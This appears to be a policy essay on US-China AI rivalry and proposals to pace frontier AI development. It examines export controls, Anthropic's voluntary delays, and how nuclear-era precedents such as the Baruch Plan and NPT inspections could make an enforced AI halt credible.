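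Qi argues that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who oppose any moratorium share the goal of containing China. If both slowing down and speeding up count as containment, almost nothing the United States did could disprove the charge. Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and expected each to want the others to slow down while it kept going. China has an interest in having other countries believe its accusations, but Ma's prediction is easier to check than Qi's charge, and anyone can test it whatever the motive behind it.

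Beijing also showed signs of taking the risks seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards. In July, Beijing had launched its own organization for international cooperation on AI, whose 29 founding members included Russia and Brazil but no major Western democracy.

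Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research center, asked in comments to ABC News: if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

### What the US government said and did

American officials said openly that they wanted to stay ahead. On September 13, President Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought AI labs should answer for what they create, but also that staying ahead of China was important.

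Washington also wanted other countries to rely on American AI. Hajdari describes a July cable in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to promote American AI products as the best available and to call attempts to build rival systems from scratch a waste of time and resources. Those arguments were about quality and cost, not the dangers of new AI projects. The cable also told diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch" for technology.

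Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on September 24 and 25. Their governments had recently agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break, and the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged them to discuss a slowdown. The summit produced steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation on AI, both of which Amodei welcomed in his next essay. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds or change which chips China can buy.

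In November, days before Trump left for Shenzhen to meet Xi again, the Commerce Department tightened its controls. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group analysis published on December 2, calls the new rule the department's biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The rule closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in data centers abroad. It also added license requirements for five countries from which chips often reach China, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries.

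The same administration had previously relaxed the controls for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and another American chipmaker, AMD, resume selling advanced chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue, and by December it had approved sales of the more capable H200. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes these deals. A government that put containing China above everything else would not have made them, and one worried mainly about unsafe Chinese AI would have asked for safety measures instead of a share of the revenue.

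### Applying the tests

The tests that would help to reveal an enforcer's aim give different results for Amodei's plan and for the government's conduct.

| Test | Amodei's plan | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop its own comparable work? | It would slow that work down | Trump and Johnson opposed government action to slow it |
| Does it open its projects to inspection? | Outside evaluators would work inside each company | It relies on auditors that companies agreed to hire |
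| Does it restrain its allies? | Companies in other democracies would also slow down | The new licenses for other countries are meant to keep chips from China |
| Does it ease restrictions when the danger falls? | Amodei wants the controls in order to keep the American lead | It eased them in exchange for revenue |

Amodei's plan does better on the first three tests. But evaluators such as METR, the American nonprofit Amodei gives as an example, might not reassure a Chinese official, because China would have no part in choosing them.

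The consistency test, which compares the stated danger with the restriction, is harder to apply. Both dangers that Amodei cited had appeared in American labs, and denying chips to China does not make those labs safer. Rhodium Group explains the indirect connection as the argument that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to require speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too.

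That is a coherent reason for controls, but it depends on the United States slowing down. If American labs continue at full speed, the same controls widen their lead. By early December the US government had tightened the controls by rule, while any slowdown at home was voluntary. Other states therefore have good reason to suspect Washington's motives, though not necessarily Amodei's, since he had asked for both the controls and a slowdown.

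### Anthropic's own slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He instead proposed a law that would let the government block the training of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that in September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for research. The proposed law would first affect the company with the most capable model, possibly Anthropic. But it would not directly reduce the American advantage in compute, whereas a low enough limit on research compute would.

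Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also asked for three bills on export controls. One, the MATCH Act, is meant to close gaps in controls on chipmaking equipment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that closing these gaps is necessary to maintain the American lead in compute.

Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this wait an experiment and a "first small step."

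The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

| Step | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
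| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the rapid advance | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later with a 60-day wait |

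The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Similarly, during a waiting period researchers can use the best model already in service, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. These estimates are very uncertain, and both sets come from the same model, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. Still, all the estimates fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

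Häggström (2026) harshly criticized the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometers per hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the wait, he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50. Lifland was more favorable, calling the wait useful practice for longer ones.

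Taken literally, Ma's prediction was wrong. Parekh reports that Anthropic delayed a model, and that OpenAI disclosed on November 30 that it had paused training its most capable models in September. But Ma also expected companies to avoid letting competitors gain on them, and these steps do not disprove that. A better test would be whether a company continues a delay after a competitor has used the time to overtake it.

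Anthropic's steps show that it was willing to accept some delay before any law required it, but they are weak evidence of how much more it would give up. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much. A company that wanted good publicity could have afforded the same steps as one that was deeply worried.

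The steps reveal much less about the American government. Anthropic does not set export policy, and a single company can sacrifice a great deal without much loss to its country. Suppose Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If Anthropic stopped for a year and OpenAI carried on, the American lead would fall only from seven months to six. To learn whether Washington would give up part of its lead for safety, other governments would need to see it slow all the leading American companies, or at least pass a law that could slow them.

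Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on December 7 that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such an agreement could last. He preferred a wider set of measures to slow AI worldwide, including chip controls.

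### Using the threat of throttling to get a deal

Such a freeze would need China's agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 6, 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI, but should use the threat to get a deal that slows both countries.

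Goldstein and Salib have long opposed an AI race between the United States and China. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's models matched leading American ones in early 2025, many Americans called for their country to make sure it won. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib argued that the rational response was collaboration. Their 2026 proposal still aims for cooperation but adds coercion as a way to achieve it.

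An example with invented values shows how such a threat could work, and how it could fail. Suppose China values its possible futures like this:

- 6 if it continues to catch up without interference
- 5 if both countries slow down and it remains free to draw level
- 2 if it refuses a deal and the United States throttles it
- 1 if it accepts a deal that keeps it in second place

Without a threat, China would refuse a mutual slowdown, because refusing would be worth 6 to it and accepting only 5. If it expected to be throttled for refusing, refusing would be worth only 2, so it would accept. It would still refuse permanent second place, because even a throttled China could build its own chips and hope to catch up.

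The threat works only if agreeing would remove it. Suppose China would get 0 if it slowed down and the United States throttled it anyway. If *r* is the probability that the United States keeps its promise, China should accept the mutual deal when

5*r* > 2, which means *r* > 40%.

Thorbecke, by contrast, wants talks on AI safety kept separate from the economic contest, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips." Beijing already suspects that safety talks are a form of containment, and tying them to chip sales could confirm that suspicion. Goldstein and Salib could reply that the chip controls exist whether or not they are discussed, and that China needs a reason to accept limits on its own AI. Separate talks might be enough to set up a hotline or share warnings about accidents, but a deal that requires China to slow down would probably have to cover chips, since they largely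 determine how fast it can develop AI.

### Widening the lead first

Anthropic and the American policymakers whom Mahmood describes would prefer the United States to negotiate from a larger lead. CNAS (2025) expected the capability gap to widen as export controls took effect, because the leader's extra compute would speed up its research.

A larger lead could make a threat more effective but the promise that comes with it less believable. In the example, suppose a larger American lead lowered the value to China of refusing a deal from 2 to 1. China would then need only 20% confidence in the American promise to accept, instead of 40%. But suppose watching the United States build that lead also reduced China's confidence from 50% to 15%. China would have accepted the deal at the start, when its expected value was 2.5, compared with 2 for refusing. It would now refuse, because the deal's expected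 value would be only 0.75, compared with 1 for refusing.

Waiting may not increase American leverage. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of chip controls would raise the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio could reach 17 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, or drop to 5 if it grew quickly. With fast growth, the United States would have more leverage in 2027 than in 2030 and should negotiate early. With slow growth, it would be tempted to wait, and the longer it waited, the more it would have to give up in an equal deal.

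In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI that powerful.

The best argument for building a lead first is that the United States could not risk slowing down with a rival close behind. Mowshowitz thinks the country already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Parrack's analysis for Forethought reached a similar conclusion based on the compute gap. Even if they are right, it is still unclear how long the United States could slow down without China's agreement. Lifland believes making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

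Lifland would therefore reverse the order. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Pausing first would give China better evidence of American intentions than a threat would, but it would also reduce the pressure on China to agree, since China could catch up while it negotiated.

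### Telling bargaining pressure from containment

The same chip restrictions could be the first step in either a threat meant to obtain a mutual deal or a policy of permanent containment. Some differences between the terms of the two approaches would be visible before anyone signed an agreement.

The clearest sign that the United States is bargaining would be an offer to lift specific restrictions in return for specific actions by China. With such an offer, Washington would answer Lee's question about what cooperation means. It could keep some details private, but if it is trying to change China's behavior, it has to tell China what change it wants.

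The offer should also bind American companies. Congress might pass limits that take effect when China accepts equivalent ones. Legislation would be stronger evidence than voluntary delays because it would apply to companies that did not want to slow down. If the United States refused to consider any limit at home, its threat could not lead to the deal Goldstein and Salib describe.

Whether China could catch up without breaking the agreement is also telling. A deal that fixed the ratio of American to Chinese compute would keep China permanently in second place, even if China signed it. A deal that let both countries add equal amounts of compute would not rule out equality, though China might reject it as too slow a way to catch up.

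The kind of restriction may also indicate whether the United States wants to bargain with China or contain it, though it is easy to misread. Cutting off rented compute is a convenient threat because the United States can restore access quickly. Denying chipmaking equipment has effects that last for years, because a factory that China cannot equip now will produce no chips later. Those lasting effects suit containment, but a country seeking a deal might also restrict equipment, since its threat to withhold chips would stop working once China could make enough of its own. Other states could therefore learn more from whether the offer included equipment than from the restriction alone.

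Washington could also reward partial steps. If one Chinese lab admitted independent evaluators and met the same standards as American labs, the United States could license a limited number of chips for it. A government pursuing containment would be reluctant to strengthen a capable competitor, even a careful one. Refusing would not prove containment was the aim, since the chips might be diverted to another lab or the Chinese military. But the United States could test that risk with a small shipment.

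Under the 2025 chip deals, China could regain access to chips without doing anything about safety. If Washington again relaxed controls in exchange for revenue or trade concessions, Beijing would have little incentive to offer safety measures, and other governments would have little reason to think the controls were meant for safety.

The timing of the November rule, just before the Shenzhen meeting, is consistent with bargaining, but also with simply wanting stronger controls. Rhodium Group expects American policy to remain muddled, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who influences the White House will keep Trump from committing fully to either strict controls or a commercial deal. If so, the controls may tighten and loosen for reasons largely unrelated to AI safety, and China would find it hard to believe that slowing its own AI would get them lifted.

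## Arrangements that take the judgment out of the enforcer's hands

Beijing would have less need to guess why Washington restricts Chinese AI if Washington did not make every decision itself. An enforcer decides which projects count as dangerous, how much danger justifies a halt, whom to target and when to stop. It could hand some of these decisions to others, or accept terms that reduce what it gains from a biased decision. Most of these arrangements have precedents in the history of nuclear weapons.

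### An outside body to decide what is dangerous

An outside body could decide which projects are dangerous and how much danger is too much. The most ambitious attempt to create one was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

The plan grew out of a report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had written for the State Department that March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with most of them if the system collapsed.

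Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, kept the authority but left mining and refining to private industry. He also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed giving the authority the sole right to research atomic explosives. He reasoned that only the best-informed agency could draw the line between dangerous and harmless work, and expected it to redraw that line as knowledge changed.

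Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working. The consultants had not asked for more. Their report, in the Nuclear Museum's copy, would have let the United States continue making bombs even after the plan began. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that required the United States to give up its bombs before the controls were working.

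| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators | The United Nations, without a veto | Each country, under its own laws |
| Who takes the first big risk | The Soviet Union, by revealing its resources | The United States, by disarming |

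### The Soviet objection

The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the Americans could continue making bombs through most of the process. The authority would have begun by surveying the world's uranium, and Washington would have learned a great deal about the Soviet program while giving up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto," because the United States could have left the process after the survey and lost almost nothing.

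Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made the same criticism. He told President Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the United States did not know about Soviet scientific progress or about Soviet uranium and thorium. He said the plan required the Soviet Union to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organization to be American in practice because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Inspections might also have revealed targets for American bombers.

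Moscow had its own reasons to object. Stalin launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. But Wallace had no stake in the Soviet program, so his agreement is better evidence that the order of steps was unfair. In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

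### Designing an AI authority after Baruch

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved international control of nuclear weapons. They blame deeper obstacles, including the difficulty of ordering the steps so that neither side was left exposed. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by having both sides move together in small steps. Suppose the leader must switch off 80 of its 90 units of compute, while its rival must open all its data centers to inspectors. They could do this in ten rounds, with the leader switching off 8 units and the rival opening a tenth of its data centers in each round. If either side quit after the first round, neither would have lost much.

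The exchange would still favor the leader, because the leader could switch its chips back on but the rival could not undo what inspectors had learned. The leader could correct this by handing the chips over to a third country at each round, as in the escrow that Patell and Guest propose.

Another obstacle was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. An AI rival would have similar fears about revealing its data centers. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear technology, because private companies develop it and use it throughout the economy. They also see no obvious point at which more AI stops adding military power, whereas extra nuclear weapons matter much less once a country can retaliate after any attack. A leader therefore has a stronger reason to keep its lead in AI than in nuclear weapons.

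In one respect, AI is a more promising case than nuclear weapons were in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think a fair bargain would have been easier to find then if both superpowers had been equally strong, and the best Chinese AI models are now only months behind the best American ones.

Even with a fair treaty, an AI authority might lack the knowledge to use its powers well. Baruch wanted his authority to lead the world in atomic research so that it could recognize danger. An AI authority that relied on the leading companies for evidence would be judging the leader on information that came from the leader. If it built frontier models to gain independent knowledge, it would be running another potentially dangerous project.

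Its membership would also matter. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to NIPP, an American defense think tank. Beijing launched it a year later with no major Western democracy among the founders. Washington would trust it no more than Moscow trusted the authority Baruch proposed.

An enforcer could use an outside body as an excuse for force. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States threaten atomic attacks on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Even if the plan's international authority was neutral on paper, the United States would have chosen its rules and imposed them on its rival while keeping its own bombs.

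### Inspecting the enforcer on equal terms

Equal inspection gives the enforcer less choice over whom to target, because a project that exceeds the limit in the enforcer's own country becomes as visible as one abroad. The NPT requires inspections only in non-nuclear-weapon states, and the United States tried to soften that inequality before the treaty opened for signature.

In 1967 Japan and the members of the European Community without nuclear weapons objected to the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries and learn trade secrets, while their American competitors would not be inspected. President Johnson responded on December 2 by offering to let the IAEA apply safeguards to American nuclear activities, saying that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves." Britain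 made a similar offer two days later. Carter (1978) quoted Johnson's statement in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*, when he sought approval for the agreement that resulted from the American offer.

The offer left out activities "with direct national security significance," and therefore the entire weapons program. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history of the negotiations by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, shows that the United States alone decided which facilities were eligible for inspection. The government could remove a facility from the list if it became associated with national security, and could move nuclear material from a listed plant to an unlisted one. Inspectors in non-nuclear-weapon states checked that nobody was diverting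 material to bombs, but they could not check this in the United States because the agreement placed no limits on what the government did with its material.

Inspectors visited few of the eligible sites. The agreement took effect in December 1980, 13 years after Johnson's speech. The United States listed more than 200 facilities, and the IAEA initially selected two reactors and a fuel plant for full inspections. Inspecting every eligible American and British facility would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget, so Australia and other countries had suggested concentrating on plants with advanced designs or strong foreign competitors.

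The offer achieved its main purpose. The bureau credits it and the British offer with helping to win over key industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of the offers. But these countries had complained of a commercial disadvantage, and the offer addressed only that complaint.

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually agreed to accept some IAEA inspections, but *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) describes these inspections as extremely limited. Inspecting one more civilian plant in a country that may legally make bombs prevents little proliferation, so the IAEA generally did so only when there was a specific benefit or a member state paid. Hibbs reports that some governments still wanted wider inspections in 2013 for the sake of equality, but most non-nuclear-weapon states cared much more about disarmament than about who had to admit inspectors.

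A national-security exclusion would do more damage in an AI agreement, because the same chips can train a commercial model one week and a military one the next. If the leader had 90 units of compute and could exclude 20, the excluded compute would be twice a rival's entire stock of 10. The leader could also move a project into an excluded data center just before the project reached the limit.

But the IAEA's reason for largely ignoring the nuclear-weapon states does not apply to loss of control over AI. That danger is probably greatest in the most advanced projects, so inspectors would do the most good by inspecting the leader.

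### When verification falls mostly on the leader

Most of the chips to inspect would be in the leading country as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. It points out that export controls make this easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to take part. The burden would be very unequal. If inspectors were assigned in proportion to the chips added since 2022, 72% would work in the United States and 10% in China, by Epoch AI's figures.

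Scher and Thiergart also consider a future in which international cooperation is unnecessary, at least for a while. Export controls and very strong security would keep frontier AI in the United States, and Washington would regulate it there. Other states would have to trust the enforcer to police itself. They could be much more confident that it was doing so if foreign inspectors checked that American developers obeyed the same limits the controls imposed on everyone else. This would reverse the NPT's inspection arrangement, since inspectors would concentrate on the state that kept the technology.

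The United States would have reasons to refuse. It has the most valuable secrets to lose, and inspectors in American data centers could not assure it that nobody was training a model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may be able to spread one large training run across many modest data centers, so inspectors would have to check smaller sites in other countries too.

Technology could protect some of the secrets. Developers could test a model inside a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's sensitive data. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a determined government and that most of their methods need years of development.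 If the leader let them in, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

### Approval from the Security Council

An enforcer could also seek other states' approval before halting a particular project, which would limit its choice of target. Thompson names four drawbacks that a powerful state accepts when it uses force through an international organization: it loses some freedom of action, has to bargain with other members, has to wait, and faces closer scrutiny afterward. A state with wider ambitions would be less willing to accept these drawbacks, so accepting them helps show that its aims are limited.

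His main case is the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States obtained twelve Security Council resolutions, the last of which, on November 29, authorized force. It did not need military help, and its coalition was something of a burden, but American officials wanted to limit the political damage from the war, particularly to relations with the Soviet Union and with smaller countries that resented American interventions. Nearly 40 countries contributed personnel, and the United States suffered no serious diplomatic setback.

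Approval also helps foreign leaders persuade their own voters. In a survey before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

Thompson's argument depends on a neutral council that is able to refuse. For AI, the two leading states are also permanent members with vetoes.

| Target of the halt | Could the Security Council approve it? | What approval would tell other states |
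|---|---|---|
| A Chinese project | Only if China agreed | China accepts the halt, so it is no longer an enforced halt |
| An American project | Only if the United States agreed | The same, with the roles reversed |
| A project in a third country | Yes, if no permanent member objected | Neither leader sees it as a trick by the other, but both may want to keep newcomers out |

A Chinese veto would be weak evidence about whether a Chinese project was safe, since China would probably veto a halt either way. The votes of other members with close ties to China would be more informative. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. If the abstention requirement also covered votes on AI halts, neither leading power could judge its own case. Both would have to agree to change the Charter.

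The veto could also let the enforcer prolong a halt. The council can lift open-ended sanctions only through a new decision, which any permanent member can block. The United States had this power over the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s. Any authorization of an AI halt should therefore expire unless the council renews it, although the target's allies could then end it too early.

Even an honest request for approval does not bind the enforcer for long. Thompson notes that international organizations typically cannot hold a powerful state to its commitments, and cites the American decision to abandon the UN before the 2003 Iraq war.

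### Enforcing a halt with the runner-up

If China helped to enforce a halt, the United States could not use the halt simply to hold China back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), contains a draft treaty on this basis. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

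The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into training methods, because better methods would make models trained below the limit more capable.

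The limit is low enough to bind both leaders. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about four times as much computing as the limit allows to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about five times as much for gpt-oss-120B. No one could accuse an enforcer that set the limit at this level of placing it just above its own best model.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could adjust the limits. The treaty would support each country's own efforts to check the other, so neither would have to rely entirely on a neutral inspectorate. Coe and Vaynman found a similar arrangement behind the NPT, in which each superpower restrained its friends because the other did the same.

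Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would cede the American technological lead, though not at once. People could continue to use existing AI, so the United States would keep its best models and far more chips to run them on. China might object to that advantage, but it would at least not have to worry that American models were improving while its own were halted.

The larger problem with a deal between the United States and China is how it would treat other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries made a deal, another state might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the coalition to use export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, direct disruption against outsiders. The United States and China would then judge Indian or French projects, and both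 would gain from stopping them. China's participation would reassure India that the halt was not a bid for American hegemony, but India could still suspect both countries of acting in their own interest.

The council can admit more members, and Scher and colleagues expect it to include other states with significant power. Adding some states without frontier projects would make its decisions more credible, though also slower. Joint enforcement could still collapse if the two leaders fell out, or if each began protecting its allies' projects.

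### Sharing the benefits

The enforcer could make its judgment less biased by giving up some of what it gains from a halt. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI to promote global security and prosperity, following the model of Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953. O'Keefe said in a Lawfare podcast that the plan's three pillars are safety regulation, benefit sharing and non-proliferation.

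Benefit sharing would change the enforcer's threshold for halting its rival more than it would change who makes the decision. In the earlier model, a private gain of 6 units lowered that threshold to 4%, compared with 10% for an impartial judge. If the enforcer had to give *T* units to other states whenever it halted the rival, its threshold would become (10 − 6 + *T*) / 100.

| Units given to others | Threshold for halting the rival | Threshold for halting itself |
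|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 30% |
| 3 | 7% | 30% |
| 6 | 10% | 30% |
| 12 | 16% | 30% |

A payment of 6 cancels the enforcer's gain, so it judges its rival as an impartial judge would. If it paid 12, it would tolerate some projects that ought to stop. These payments don't make the enforcer more willing to stop its own project. The safety regulation in O'Keefe's plan could, but if the democracies wrote and applied the rules themselves, China would have to trust their claim that the rules were strict.

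Nobody could calculate the right payment in practice, because much of the gain from a lead is military and political. The enforcer might also cut off the benefits later. Outsiders would be safer with chips than with access to American models, and safest with the factories to make their own chips. But the harder a benefit is to take back, the more it could help a future rival. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a related draft treaty, supports selling chips to members but recommends tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, because a country might otherwise join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave.

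### A rule for ending the halt

A rule agreed in advance could take the final decision away from the enforcer. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) examines how countries that had agreed to cap the computing power used for training could decide when to raise the cap. Finke looked at earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including the NPT and the Washington Naval Treaty, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the agreement altogether. They mostly covered what happens when one country wants to leave.

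Finke wants a condition that tracks the real danger, that everyone can verify, and that leaves governments some control. No single condition does all three well, and most could be exploited.

| Condition for easing the limits | Advantage | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Everyone knows when it arrives | Developers prepare to race as soon as it does |
| Approval by a council of experts | It addresses the danger directly | Governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts |
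| A period without serious AI incidents | Observers can count incidents | A state that wants the limits to continue could cause one |
| A joint global AI project | It reduces competition between developers | A state whose participation is essential could hold out |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organization to propose the conditions, which would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the member states had not accepted a set of conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data center so far took to build.

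Finke had a voluntary agreement in mind, but an enforced halt could also expire unless an independent body renewed it. The enforcer would then have to show that the danger remained, instead of waiting for the target to prove that it had passed.

The leader could also take advantage of expiry. If it had nine times as much compute as its rival, it might expect to win a renewed race, so it could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to lapse. The notice period also favors the leader. Four months might give a rival time to build one data center, but the leader could begin training in those it already had. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

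### Why a leader would accept, and who would hold it to its word

All these arrangements ask the strongest state to give up an advantage that no one else can take from it. In 1946 many influential Americans saw no need to do so. Some regarded the bomb as a "winning weapon" that gave the United States diplomatic power, and many expected the American monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe mention a war plan that assumed it would probably last until 1956, but it ended in 1949.

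A leader that expects its lead to be short has less to lose from a shared rule. In the model, an enforcer that valued its lead at 5 instead of 20 would stop its own project at 15% instead of 30%. American officials who believe China is only months behind should therefore find a binding agreement more attractive than officials who think chip controls will widen the gap.

Greater fear of catastrophe would have a similar effect, since a lead is worth little to a state that expects its own project to destroy it. But Zaidi and Dafoe found that support for international control in the 1940s was often short-lived. Some officials backed it only if the United States gave up nothing, and others changed their minds as their view of the Soviet Union changed.

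The leader may also need something from other states. The United States offered to accept safeguards in 1967 because it needed Japan and West Germany to join the NPT, and it went to the Security Council in 1990 because it wanted political support. Neither step reduced its power much. An AI leader would probably also make concessions that give up little power, admitting inspectors to commercial data centers long before military ones.

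It would be difficult to punish the leader for breaking a serious limit it had accepted. Baruch wanted to abolish the Security Council veto so that violators could be punished, but Wallace and other critics thought the veto would make no difference, because once a great power had broken the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, including by going to war, whatever the Council did. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

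Countries that supply the leader have some leverage. Taiwan could stop making chips for American data centers, and because AI chips typically last only a few years, an embargo would eventually hurt. But a leader that broke the agreement might need only months to finish a dangerous project. Taiwan also relies on American protection, so it would be reluctant to impose an embargo. Rivals could sabotage the project instead, but they would risk war with the strongest military power.

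Finke mentions a more direct solution, proposed by other researchers, in which the members of an agreement would jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any member could stop AI development by withholding its key. Members would then not need to assemble a coalition after a violation. Nobody has built such a system, and it would not cover chips that the leader had hidden. China could also withhold its key from American data centers to catch up, so it would have the same kind of conflict of interest as an American enforcer.
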